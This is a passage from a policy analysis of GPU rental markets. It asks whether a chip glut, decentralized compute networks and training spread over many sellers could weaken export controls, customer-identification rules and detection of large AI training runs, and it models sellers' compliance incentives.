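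Exchanges are better placed to identify hosts than customers. A host paid in AKT has to sell the tokens to get ordinary money, and an exchange that handles the sale generally has to identify the seller. Exchanges have more trouble telling which token buyers are computing customers, because most people who buy a token never rent a GPU. A customer who pays for ACT by card also doesn't need an exchange account.

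A duty on the software's developers would depend on how much control they have. Overclock Labs writes Akash's upgrades, but the network's participants vote on whether to adopt them. In March 2026, participants approved the new payment system with 99.7 percent of the vote. They could presumably reject an upgrade that added identity checks, and the company couldn't impose it.

### The Tornado Cash precedent

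US courts have considered what the government can do about software that nobody operates. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many people so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. The Treasury Department sanctioned it in 2022, alleging that North Korean hackers and others had used it to launder money. Its core consisted of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when somebody uses them. Its developers had permanently given up the ability to change or stop these contracts.

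Users sued, and in November 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. The Treasury had acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block foreign-owned property. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the court did not consider the unchangeable contracts property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. A lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines, but the appeals court rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

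The Treasury lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025, without appealing. It removed Tornado Cash's website and contracts from the sanctions list but kept the developer Roman Semenov on it (DeFi Education Fund, *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, 2025). The court had also left open whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an organization (Paul Hastings, *A Whirlwind of Change*).

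The ruling matters for computing because the 2024 identification proposal relies on the same statute. A network could argue that its matching software is no more anyone's property than Tornado Cash's contracts were. That argument might succeed for unchangeable code, at least in the three states the Fifth Circuit covers, but Akash's software can be changed. Its participants replaced the payment system in 2026 and have since approved moving AKT to another blockchain, Solana, though CoinMarketCap could not confirm in November that the move was complete (*What is Akash Network (AKT)?*, 2026). In *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, BCLP doubts that the court's reasoning would protect a network whose organization keeps some control over how it runs.

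The analogy to Tornado Cash fails more completely for the hardware. Tornado Cash's code could move money without anyone supplying a particular machine for a particular user, but a rental network can't do anything for a customer until a host provides a GPU. The GPU is plainly property, like the vending machine. Its owner can turn customers away, and it is physically located in some country. A duty on hosts would therefore apply whether or not anyone owns the matching software, and a government could enforce it against any host it found in its territory.

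Courts have had much less difficulty with services that have an identifiable operator. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Prosecutors had to prove that Sterlingov was the operator, and the court accepted their forensic evidence. For most compute networks, too, finding the hosts and the website's operator is likely to be harder than establishing that the law applies to them. Hosts abroad are a separate problem because the 2024 proposal doesn't cover them.

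### Chinese developers and decentralized GPUs

The best-known evidence that Chinese developers have used such arrangements is an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report. Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game* reprints long extracts from it. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for AI servers, and his company put more than 300 of them in a data center in Brisbane. Three weeks later, a company in Beijing was using them. On the platforms that Aw and others used, a smart contract set the terms and customers paid in cryptocurrency. Aw said that even the servers' supplier might not know who the buyer was.

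Lawyers told the Journal nobody involved was breaking the law. With eight H100s per server, the Brisbane site would have had at least 2,400 chips, more than three times the limit in the remote access rule. A host in the same position today would need a licence if it knew its customer was headquartered in China, and choosing not to ask would be a weak defense.

A single company with outside investors and space in a commercial data center supplied the computing power, although the Journal called this a decentralized model. The investors and the data center presumably knew who Aw was, so an investigator could have found the host without tracing any cryptocurrency. The customer would have been harder to identify. Nothing in the Journal's report suggests that thousands of hobbyists' machines could have done the same work.

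No public report since then appears to document a Chinese developer renting through a token-paid network on a similar scale. The larger leases reported later, including those of Megaspeed and INF Tech, went through conventional companies. Chinese developers may have had little reason to accept the inconvenience of a decentralized network while they could legally sign an ordinary lease. Anonymous use would also be hard for reporters to detect, so the lack of later cases is only weak evidence that it is rare. The remote access rule, in force only since November 19, 2026, gives some customers a stronger reason to rent anonymously.

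## Whether a glut would move chips to these sellers

A customer who wants to rent anonymously still needs an owner who will offer useful GPUs. Owners of advanced chips can usually earn more from contracts with large customers. In a glut, they would lose some of those contracts and have to decide what to do with the idle hardware.

### The owner's decision

An owner who has already paid for a GPU doesn't get the money back by switching it off. It is therefore worth keeping the GPU on offer as long as

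price × utilization × (1 − platform fee) > running cost

Utilization is the share of available hours for which somebody actually rents the GPU. Suppose running it costs $0.23 an hour, customers rent it half the time and the platform keeps 25 percent of what they pay. The lowest price worth accepting is then

$0.23 ÷ (0.50 × 0.75) ≈ $0.61 an hour

The $0.23 is roughly the hourly cost of electricity for an H100. Nvidia's eight-GPU H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. If cooling adds 30 percent and electricity costs 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, running each GPU costs 23 cents an hour. The cost would be higher with floor space, internet access and repairs included, and lower when the GPU is idle because it draws less power.

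The other two inputs are harder to estimate. The fee is an assumption, since the big platforms don't make theirs clear. The best available utilization figures are Akash's for 2026. The floor is about $0.64 at the 48 percent utilization Akash recorded in June, and $1.23 at its first-quarter average of 25 percent.

Market prices are well above this floor price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists H100s from $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Even the lowest price would have to fall by almost 60 percent before a host with half its hours rented had a reason to switch off. Most H100s would therefore stay on the market in a glut, but we can't tell from the floor price which kind of seller would offer them.

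An owner with a whole cluster would much prefer to lease it to one customer, who pays for every hour whether or not the chips are busy. A GPU listed on a platform at $1.49 an hour brings in an average of $0.56 an hour if it is rented half the time and the platform takes a 25 percent fee. SemiAnalysis reported a one-year contract price of $2.35 an hour for March 2026. The platform price would have to be about $6.27 to match that. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a page on Akash's website, advertises H100s on Akash at $2.73, which would bring in $1.02 on the same assumptions.

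An owner could therefore cut the contract price by more than half and still earn more than on a platform. SpaceX struggled to connect its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites, and rented the whole facility to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Someone with one or two servers can rarely get a contract like this.

Selling makes sense for an owner if the buyer offers more than the GPU would earn from hosting. After running costs, the $1.49 listing leaves about $0.33 an hour, or $2,900 a year, so an offer above roughly $8,600 would exceed three years of hosting income. The new owner then faces the same choice, but with a much smaller investment to recover. Switching the GPU off is the last resort, because it keeps losing value while earning nothing.

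### What happened to Ethereum's GPUs

The closest precedent is the Merge, the change that ended mining on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum on September 15, 2022. Until then, people had earned coins by using GPUs to perform enormous numbers of simple calculations, called hashes, that secured the network. Afterward, they could no longer earn anything on Ethereum with those GPUs.

Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) put the computing power freed at about 900 trillion hashes a second, perhaps 20 million GPUs. That is 45 million hashes a second per card, which is plausible for the gaming cards that miners used. Hashrate Index, a mining-industry site, valued the GPUs at $7.19 billion. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that as many as a million people had been mining, with equipment worth more than $10 billion.

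The easiest alternative was to mine another coin. On the day of the Merge, an analyst quoted by BNN Bloomberg calculated that about a quarter of Ethereum's computing power was moving to other networks. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) later found in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* that the increase on those networks equaled at least 41 percent of Ethereum's former total at its peak. More than five months later, 12 percent remained, although mining had become almost ten times less profitable.

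Other owners shut down altogether. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022) cites an estimate that 20 to 30 percent of miners did so. According to PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022), miners sold cards on the secondhand market before the Merge, and Hashrate Index found that prices of three popular Nvidia models had fallen by about 60 percent in the year to August 2022. Low cryptocurrency prices contributed to that fall, so it doesn't show how many cards were sold. There is no good count of scrapped cards either.

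Nobody seems to have counted the GPUs that went into rental. CoinDesk's *Large Ethereum Miners Look to Cloud Computing, AI Ahead of The Merge* (2022) describes large mining companies that hoped to reuse their data centers for rental. CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner, was already renting out GPUs by then, but it grew large by buying new data center chips.

Most miners had little to offer a rental customer. Mining needs little bandwidth, so they could put gaming cards in cheap machines with weak processors and slow internet connections. Many of the cards had 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100. The Block's *What’s left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) described most miners as small and reported an estimate that about 90 percent of the network would have no further use for its GPUs in mining. Demand for AI computing was also still modest, because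 OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until two months after the Merge.

The miners who stayed for a tenth of the profit behaved as one would expect from the floor price. Rental's small role in 2022 is weaker evidence about a future glut, because an idle H100 server is already suited to AI work and its owner could list it within days. Miners could also sell their cards to gamers, but data center GPUs have no such second market, so whoever buys a used one will probably either run AI on it or rent it out.

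### H100 prices since 2023

No single price series covers the whole period. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025), a post on the vendor Introl's blog, covers the early years and also quotes an index from the data company Silicon Data. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) gives summer 2026 prices from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) covers October, and 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) extends the Silicon Data index to late November.

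| Date | H100 price per hour | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, probably 2023 | $8.00 | Probably advertised prices | Crosley |
| September 2024 | $3.06 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| June 2025 | $2.36 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn price | 정 |
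| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn price | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions | EconoTimes |
| Late November 2026 | about $3.11 | Silicon Data index | 星島日報 |

Crosley dates the $8 peak to late 2024, but the index was $3.06 that September, so the figure fits the 2023 shortage much better. Small differences between rows mean little because the measures differ so much. In mid-October, for example, the median advertised price was $3.53, while customers in the neocloud index were paying $2.74. 星島日報 describes the November price as still below the level of September 2024, so Silicon Data may also have revised its index.

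Rents fell steeply until the autumn of 2025, while neoclouds had plenty of GPUs and competed to rent them out. Demand then surged, and by late November 2026 the Silicon Data index was almost 60 percent higher than a year earlier. Most observers had expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down further. Tighter credit may explain part of the rise. Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) mentions a suggestion by the website ZeroHedge that lenders now lend less against chips, which forces some would-be buyers to rent.

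No published series gives small platforms' market share over time, so it is unclear whether their share grew while prices were falling. Crosley reports that more than 300 providers had entered the market by late 2025, which is consistent with such growth. But a count of sellers doesn't show how much each one rented out, and the new sellers may have caused the fall in prices.

The shortage produced small resellers too. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of customers who divided up their clusters and sublet the parts. High prices gave them a reason to rent out spare servers. A rise in the number of resellers therefore wouldn't by itself be evidence of a glut.

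### The market in early December 2026

There is no general glut now. Rents for some of the newest chips have fallen from very high levels, but an H100 still earns about five times the $0.61 floor.

The clearest sign of cooling comes from SpaceX. Parekh reports that it cut the rent on smaller clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much, so smaller customers no longer pay a surcharge, but they still pay far more than they would for an H100. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, against a market price of $6.53.

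Ornn's index of actual deals has also fallen. By late November, B300 rents were down 24 percent since mid-October, and H200 rents were down 16 percent from their recent peak. In the week to November 28, rents rose for the B200, H100 and H200 but fell for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The same article put the B300 at $10.85, four days after Liquid Compute's index had it at $7.19. With indices this far apart, a few weeks of decline in one of them don't establish a trend.

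Older chips were getting more expensive to rent until very recently. 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026) reported in May that rents had risen 20 percent during the year for the H100 and 15 percent for the A100, the generation before. In November CoreWeave's chief executive said its prices for these two generations had risen 30 to 50 percent in one quarter.

A shortage of memory chips is also holding back new supply. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects. Memory was still scarce in December, when Android Authority reported an estimate by the research firm IDC that supply agreements and AI orders were taking about half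 of available capacity.

JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Parekh quotes these figures from The Information. If demand grows more slowly than shipments, a glut is more likely in 2027 than in 2026.

### Racks, lenders and cheaper large sellers

Many of the newest chips can't go to small hosts, because Nvidia sells them in liquid-cooled racks of 72. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts of data center power with about 24,000 GB300 chips, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts per chip and 150 kilowatts per rack. A typical American house with a 200-amp connection can draw at most 48 kilowatts. Even a small commercial data center would often need new plumbing and wiring to install one of these racks.

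This limits where the hardware can be installed, but it doesn't stop the owner of a large data center from listing part of a rack on a platform. Whether the owner may do so often depends on a lender. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that two CoreWeave loan documents cap borrowing at 90 cents per dollar of an investment-grade customer's contract and 75 cents per dollar of any other customer's. An hourly customer on a platform signs no contract that a bank could lend against. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds that the cash from each of the company's financed deals goes first to repaying that deal's loan. Lenders with this much control would presumably prefer another long lease to many hourly rentals.

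Nvidia also has reasons to keep its customers' data centers running. Parekh explains that, as of its July quarter, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, including promises to buy computing capacity and to pay landlords if tenants default. If a neocloud lost its main customer, Nvidia might end up renting the chips itself.

Long contracts also slow any shift. Most GPU rental by value is under contract, and the largest deals run for four or five years. A fall in demand would release these chips gradually, as each contract ended or its customer failed.

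Customers may not rent from these sellers even if a glut gives them more chips. Businesses with valuable data want security certifications and a supplier they can hold responsible, which is why Runpod has moved away from individual hosts. If large sellers cut their prices, these customers have even less reason to try a small one. The highest H100 price in IntuitionLabs' list is more than four times the lowest, so the expensive clouds could cut prices a long way before reaching their running costs. As SpaceX has shown, a large owner with idle chips may offer smaller customers a discount before considering any other outlet.

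### Failed companies and displaced customers

The case for a shift depends largely on owners running out of better options. In October 2026 CoreWeave's bonds fell to levels that investors consider distressed, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Smaller neoclouds without CoreWeave's long contracts could be in more danger if rental prices fell. Under at least one of CoreWeave's loans, repayments stay the same even when the customer's contract weakens. A company in that position needs cash quickly and might take hourly customers on whatever terms it could get.

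If it failed anyway, its creditors would probably look first for one buyer or tenant for each site. Some of the hardware could still reach small sellers, especially clusters too small or too old to interest a large customer. A firm that bought H100 servers cheaply at a liquidation could profit at rental prices that would have ruined the previous owner. This is perhaps the most plausible way for a glut to strengthen small resellers, because they would get both chips and low costs.

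Individual hosts need even less incentive to rent out their chips. Someone who bought a server for a project that has ended will accept any rent above the running cost, just as some miners kept mining after Ethereum's Merge. Token rewards can lower the minimum rent they will accept even further.

New rules have displaced customers and chips at the same time. Nvidia was restricting Chinese rentals even before the remote access rule took effect. On November 9, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese customers. *GPU现货积压，租金跌超30%！中国公司合法远程租用位于他国英伟达芯片被堵死* (凤凰网, 2026) cites an industry estimate that renting abroad could have met up to about a quarter of China's demand for AI computing.

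Some of those customers may now look for small sellers that ask fewer questions. So far, the owners of the chips they used to rent have looked for buyers or American renters. There are no reports of large numbers of servers appearing on peer-to-peer platforms, though the rule is less than three weeks old.

### Which chips could move

The servers most likely to reach these sellers are eight-GPU machines with A100s, H100s or H200s whose contracts have ended. They are usually air-cooled, work independently of one another and fit into ordinary data centers. Prices are also weakening for small clusters. Elon Musk said in late November that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk runs SpaceX and has an interest in how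 investors see this market, but his remark is consistent with the company's price cuts.

GPUs released before 2020 are closer to their price floor. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that their median advertised price fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while newer models became more expensive. Large clouds may soon want to use the space and electricity these GPUs take up for something else. These chips matter little for training large models or for export controls, though a hacker could still use one.

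The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up are almost three times Sacra's estimate of all the GPUs on Vast.ai. If even 5 percent of these newer chips ended up with small sellers, that would be 2,500 chips, more than three times the limit in the remote access rule. Nothing suggests that SpaceX plans this.

To detect a shift, researchers would need published monthly totals of rented GPU-hours by chip model and type of seller. Akash's public records come close to this for one small network. Vast.ai and Runpod could publish similar totals without naming any customer. Listings alone would mislead, because a glut would increase the number of idle chips listed on platforms whether or not anyone rented them.

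Prices could give an earlier warning. If owners were sending surplus chips to platforms, rents there should fall faster than contract rents for the same model. The data for such a comparison may already exist. SemiAnalysis continuously collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, but the index combines them into one figure. Exchanges are also preparing futures contracts on computing power. In *AI compute has a governance problem*, Gupta counts three regulated trading venues with competing products, including CME Group. Futures would make prices easier to follow, but they wouldn't show who was renting out the chips.

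Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software checks the identity and location of individual chips and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to 凤凰网. The outlet also reports that cloud companies outside the United States must now install the software and that the data goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That data could reveal a cluster being broken up and moved to many small sites, but it would not reveal an owner who listed servers on a platform without moving them.

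## Whether anyone can see a training run spread over many sellers

The reporting duty in the 2024 proposal depended on a single seller seeing enough of a large training run to recognize it. That made sense when developers trained each large model in one data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that such centers appeal to regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. If a developer rents from many sellers at once, each sees only its own part of the work, and nobody is responsible for adding the parts together.

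### Counting a customer's operations

Heim and colleagues propose that sellers use two measurements, compute accounting and workload classification. Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer's rented chips perform. The simplest version calculates this using only the invoice and the chips' specifications, then adjusts the result for the share of peak speed that a typical job achieves.

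A more exact version uses hardware readings. Chips count the instructions they execute, and the seller can also measure memory traffic, data passing between machines and electricity use. Both versions give only an upper limit for any one job, because the customer may have run several.

Take about 760 H100s, the remote access rule's limit. If they run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they perform:

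760 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about one forty-third of the 10^26 operations named in Order 14110, but it is still a lot of training. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run by multiplying the model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each piece of text) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and by six. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 operations by this rule. Open Athena called it the largest open and live training run in history.

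A developer would need about 32,500 H100s to perform 10^26 operations in the same 90 days. Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000, assuming the chips run at 34 percent of peak speed, but Nvidia's published 16-bit speed implies about 38,000 on that assumption.

A developer might start training a model with one seller and continue with another. Each seller would record only part of the total, but would still see tens of thousands of chips working at once. Heim and colleagues therefore want sellers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. Recording the rate doesn't help when the developer uses many sellers at the same time, because each seller's rate is small too. If every seller supplied one server with eight H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would need more than 4,000 sellers, and each would see about 2.5 × 10^22 operations.

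Small sellers could not supply enough GPUs for such a run today. Sacra's estimate of the total number of GPUs on Vast.ai is only about half the number needed, even if all of them were H100s. A platform can add up a customer's rentals across all its hosts. On Akash, anyone can add up the leases of one wallet, but the public record doesn't show whether two wallets belong to the same person.

### Recognizing the work as training

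Workload classification is an attempt to identify what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues would first exclude the vast majority of jobs as too small, since they expected frontier training in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips. For the remaining customers, the seller would look for signs of training, such as chips working at a fairly constant rate, regular patterns of communication between machines, and little traffic with the outside internet. It could also ask customers what they were doing and compare their answers with these signs. In six interviews, cloud companies said they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

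The evidence on accuracy is encouraging, but it comes from tests that are not very close to the real task. Classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs reached 95 percent accuracy, but they were telling ten model designs apart, not training from inference. Much of this research used jobs that the researchers ran themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

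If a run is spread over thousands of sellers, the size filter discards every part of it. A seller could drop the filter but would then have to classify the jobs of ordinary customers who rent a server or two. At a 5 percent error rate, a seller with 2,000 such jobs would misjudge about 100 of them.

Internet traffic may be another clue. Machines that train together over the internet have to exchange data, and sellers already meter traffic in and out. Heim and colleagues note that the volume and timing of this traffic can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in a job. But plenty of ordinary software also sends large amounts of data, and one seller couldn't tell from the traffic how big the whole run was.

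Some training also looks like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to each problem, and the developer adjusts the model based on how those answers score. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the INTELLECT-2 project trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with more than 800 machines. The machines producing answers used four times as much computing as those updating the model. A seller that supplied only machines producing answers could reasonably have classified the job as inference.

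### The largest runs on dispersed machines

GPUs training a model in a data center constantly exchange updates over very fast connections. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model the usual way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. Developers have made dispersed training practical by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. Some also divide the model so that each machine holds only a part. The largest technology companies are also linking their own data centers, but a company that controls every site can see the total computing power used.

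The largest completed run with published figures appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join and earn rewards through a blockchain. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 17 participants at a time and at least 70 over the whole run. If each used the minimum, about 135 chips were working at once, less than half the number needed to reach the remote access rule's limit. The model did about as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) said people would have been pleased to use the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it was perhaps "a bit old fashioned" now.

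Less powerful machines can join a training run if each holds only part of the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model trained over 40 days on 330 machines, most of which had consumer GPUs. Machines left the run 607 times without stopping it.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a test on 48 older A100 chips rented from several providers in five US data centers. The team stopped it after about two days to save money, long before the model could have been useful. The test is a small but real example of one developer spreading a run over several sellers. A provider that supplied ten of the chips at $1.25 an hour would have billed about $600, which is unlikely to attract attention.

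The table estimates operations with the six-times rule.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Operations | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Unclear | 2.9 × 10^23 | Unclear |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 135 B200s at a time | 4.8 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
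| Orion-100B (about mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 6.6 × 10^20 | 65% of data center speed |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of an H100 cluster's efficiency |

The Consilience training run was also partly a test. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says it verified that training over the internet works at a significant size, and announces a move to several new models.

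The efficiency figures measure different things, and Covenant-72B's 94.5 percent overstates the method's efficiency. It accounts for the time chips spend waiting for updates, but not for the learning lost because groups of machines work separately between exchanges. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 groups, the same result would take six times as many operations.

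At the $2.35 an hour that one-year H100 contracts cost in March 2026, renting 32,500 chips for 90 days would cost about $165 million. Such a penalty, requiring six times as much computing, would raise that to almost $1 billion. A developer that could rent one large cluster would need a very strong reason to spread the work over thousands of small sellers.

Participants in another project didn't need to exchange constant updates. For 70 days in the summer of 2026, they took the current best version of an 8.6-billion-parameter model, trained it however they liked and submitted the result. A submission replaced the best version if it predicted text measurably better, which happened 203 times. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the final model beat Covenant-72B on 10 of 11 tests with about an eighth of the parameters. The project gives no total for the computing used, and perhaps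 nobody knows it, because participants chose their own hardware and training times. A reporting threshold based on the number of operations would be very hard to apply to such a model.

Identity checks would also give confusing results for an open project, because each seller's customer is a participant. The sellers' records would name dozens of people and perhaps not the organization developing the model.

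All these projects published what they were doing, so they provide little evidence about whether sellers would detect a secret run. They also used central services whose operators could see more of the run than any seller could. One service admitted every machine to the Pluralis-8B run, for example, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's online storage. An investigator who knew about a run might learn more from its organizer than from hundreds of hosts.

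### How far behind the frontier

Covenant-72B used about one two-hundredth of the 10^26-operation threshold in Order 14110, which frontier models exceed. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest dispersed runs used about one-thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4.

Epoch AI found that dispersed training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently been growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, dispersed training would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, mainly because organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network shows that larger pools of hardware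 are possible when participants earn money. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a frontier run.

The 2026 runs do not yet show 20-fold growth. Covenant-72B falls within the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 operations that Epoch AI already gave for the largest dispersed runs in 2025. A bigger run may be under way or unpublished, and one year is a short time to judge a trend. But if frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between them and dispersed runs has probably widened in 2026.

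### Why banks can add up deposits

Heim and colleagues compare disguising a training run to structuring, the splitting of bank deposits to avoid reports. Banks have better ways to catch structuring than compute sellers have to catch a disguised run. A bank holds an identity number for each customer, so it can add up one person's deposits across accounts and branches. US rules require it to treat same-day cash transactions as a single transaction if it knows they are for the same person.

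A bank can't see deposits at other banks, but all banks report to the same Treasury agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which can combine their reports. Structuring is also a crime in itself, and banks must report it when they suspect it. A series of deposits just below $10,000 can therefore attract attention even though no single deposit requires a report.

GPU sellers have no shared record of this kind. Under the 2024 proposal, each seller would have kept its own customer files, and the government would have received training reports only from sellers that had already recognized a run. The proposal also left out the identity number, so officials who obtained files from several sellers would have had more trouble matching a customer's accounts, for example if one seller had listed the parent company and another its subsidiary.

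A combined total would also be less informative for computing than for money. Ten deposits of $9,000 always add up to $90,000, but ten GPU rentals may be ten unrelated jobs. The total would show the largest training run the customer could have carried out, but not whether the customer did carry one out.

### Which aim suffers most

Spreading work over many sellers most hinders the detection of large training runs, which depends on knowing how much computing a customer uses in total. It has little effect on efforts against malicious cyber activity, because hackers and other customers with short jobs need far less computing than a reportable training run and usually rent it all from one seller. If that seller has verified the customer's identity, investigators can use the record regardless of what the customer rents elsewhere.

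Spreading rentals over many sellers weakens export controls less than it weakens the detection of training runs, but more than it weakens cyber investigations. A seller can ask where a customer's parent company has its headquarters even if the customer rents a single server. But the remote access rule applies only above its size limit, so a Chinese company that rented from several unlinked data centers could stay below the limit at each one.

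Training runs spread over many sellers are still much smaller than frontier runs, so losing sight of frontier training this way is still mostly hypothetical. The problem would matter sooner under a lower computing threshold meant to cover specialized models, such as biological ones, that need much less computing.

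## Whether price competition weakens compliance

Identification rules also depend on sellers obeying them. Checking customers costs money and drives some of them away, so a seller earns more by skipping the checks unless officials catch it. A glut of GPUs would reduce sellers' future profits, so they would have less to lose by breaking the rules. Studies of other industries support some parts of this argument and contradict others, and nobody seems to have tested it on GPU rental companies.

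### The seller's calculation

A seller that cares only about money complies if

C < p × (F + V)

C is the yearly cost of complying, p is the chance that officials catch a violation in a given year, and F is the fine. V is the future profit the seller would lose if the case put it out of business. Banking economists call V franchise value or charter value. The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* (2024) defines it as the present value of all future excess profits, and suggests that the prospect of losing it could discourage banks from taking risks.

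Take some invented numbers. Compliance costs $2 million a year, the chance of detection is 2 percent, the fine is $50 million and future profits are worth $100 million. The expected loss from breaking the rule is

2% × ($50 million + $100 million) = $3 million

This is more than the $2 million cost of compliance, so the seller complies. If a glut cuts its future profits to $20 million, the expected loss becomes

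2% × ($50 million + $20 million) = $1.4 million

Breaking the rule is now cheaper. With these numbers, the seller changes its mind when its future profits fall below $50 million.

A company near bankruptcy has even less reason to comply because it can't pay the whole fine. If it could pay only $10 million of a $30 million fine, a 2 percent chance of detection would give it an expected loss of $200,000, compared with $600,000 for a solvent seller. A bigger fine wouldn't change that, but more inspections could. The solvent seller would comply again if the chance of detection rose from 2 to 3 percent, while the nearly bankrupt one would comply only at about 7 percent. Prison is a stronger threat to the managers of a failing company, since bankruptcy doesn't protect them from it. The 2024 identification proposal would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for willful violations.

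### The cost of turning customers away

C also includes the profit a seller loses when customers refuse or fail the checks. This loss could rise sharply in a glut because the chips may then stay idle, whereas in a shortage another customer would soon rent them.

Suppose a customer wants 100 H100s for a year but can't satisfy the seller's checks. At $2.35 an hour, the one-year contract price of March 2026, a seller that found a replacement within two weeks would lose about $71,000 after saving 23 cents an hour in running costs. In a glut the price might fall to $1.50 and the chips might find no other customer all year:

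100 × 8,760 hours × ($1.50 − $0.23) ≈ $1.1 million

Refusing the customer would then cost the seller more than 15 times as much, even though each hour of rental was worth less. Because this loss is immediate and certain, it may tempt a struggling seller to accept the customer more than the fall in the seller's long-term value does.

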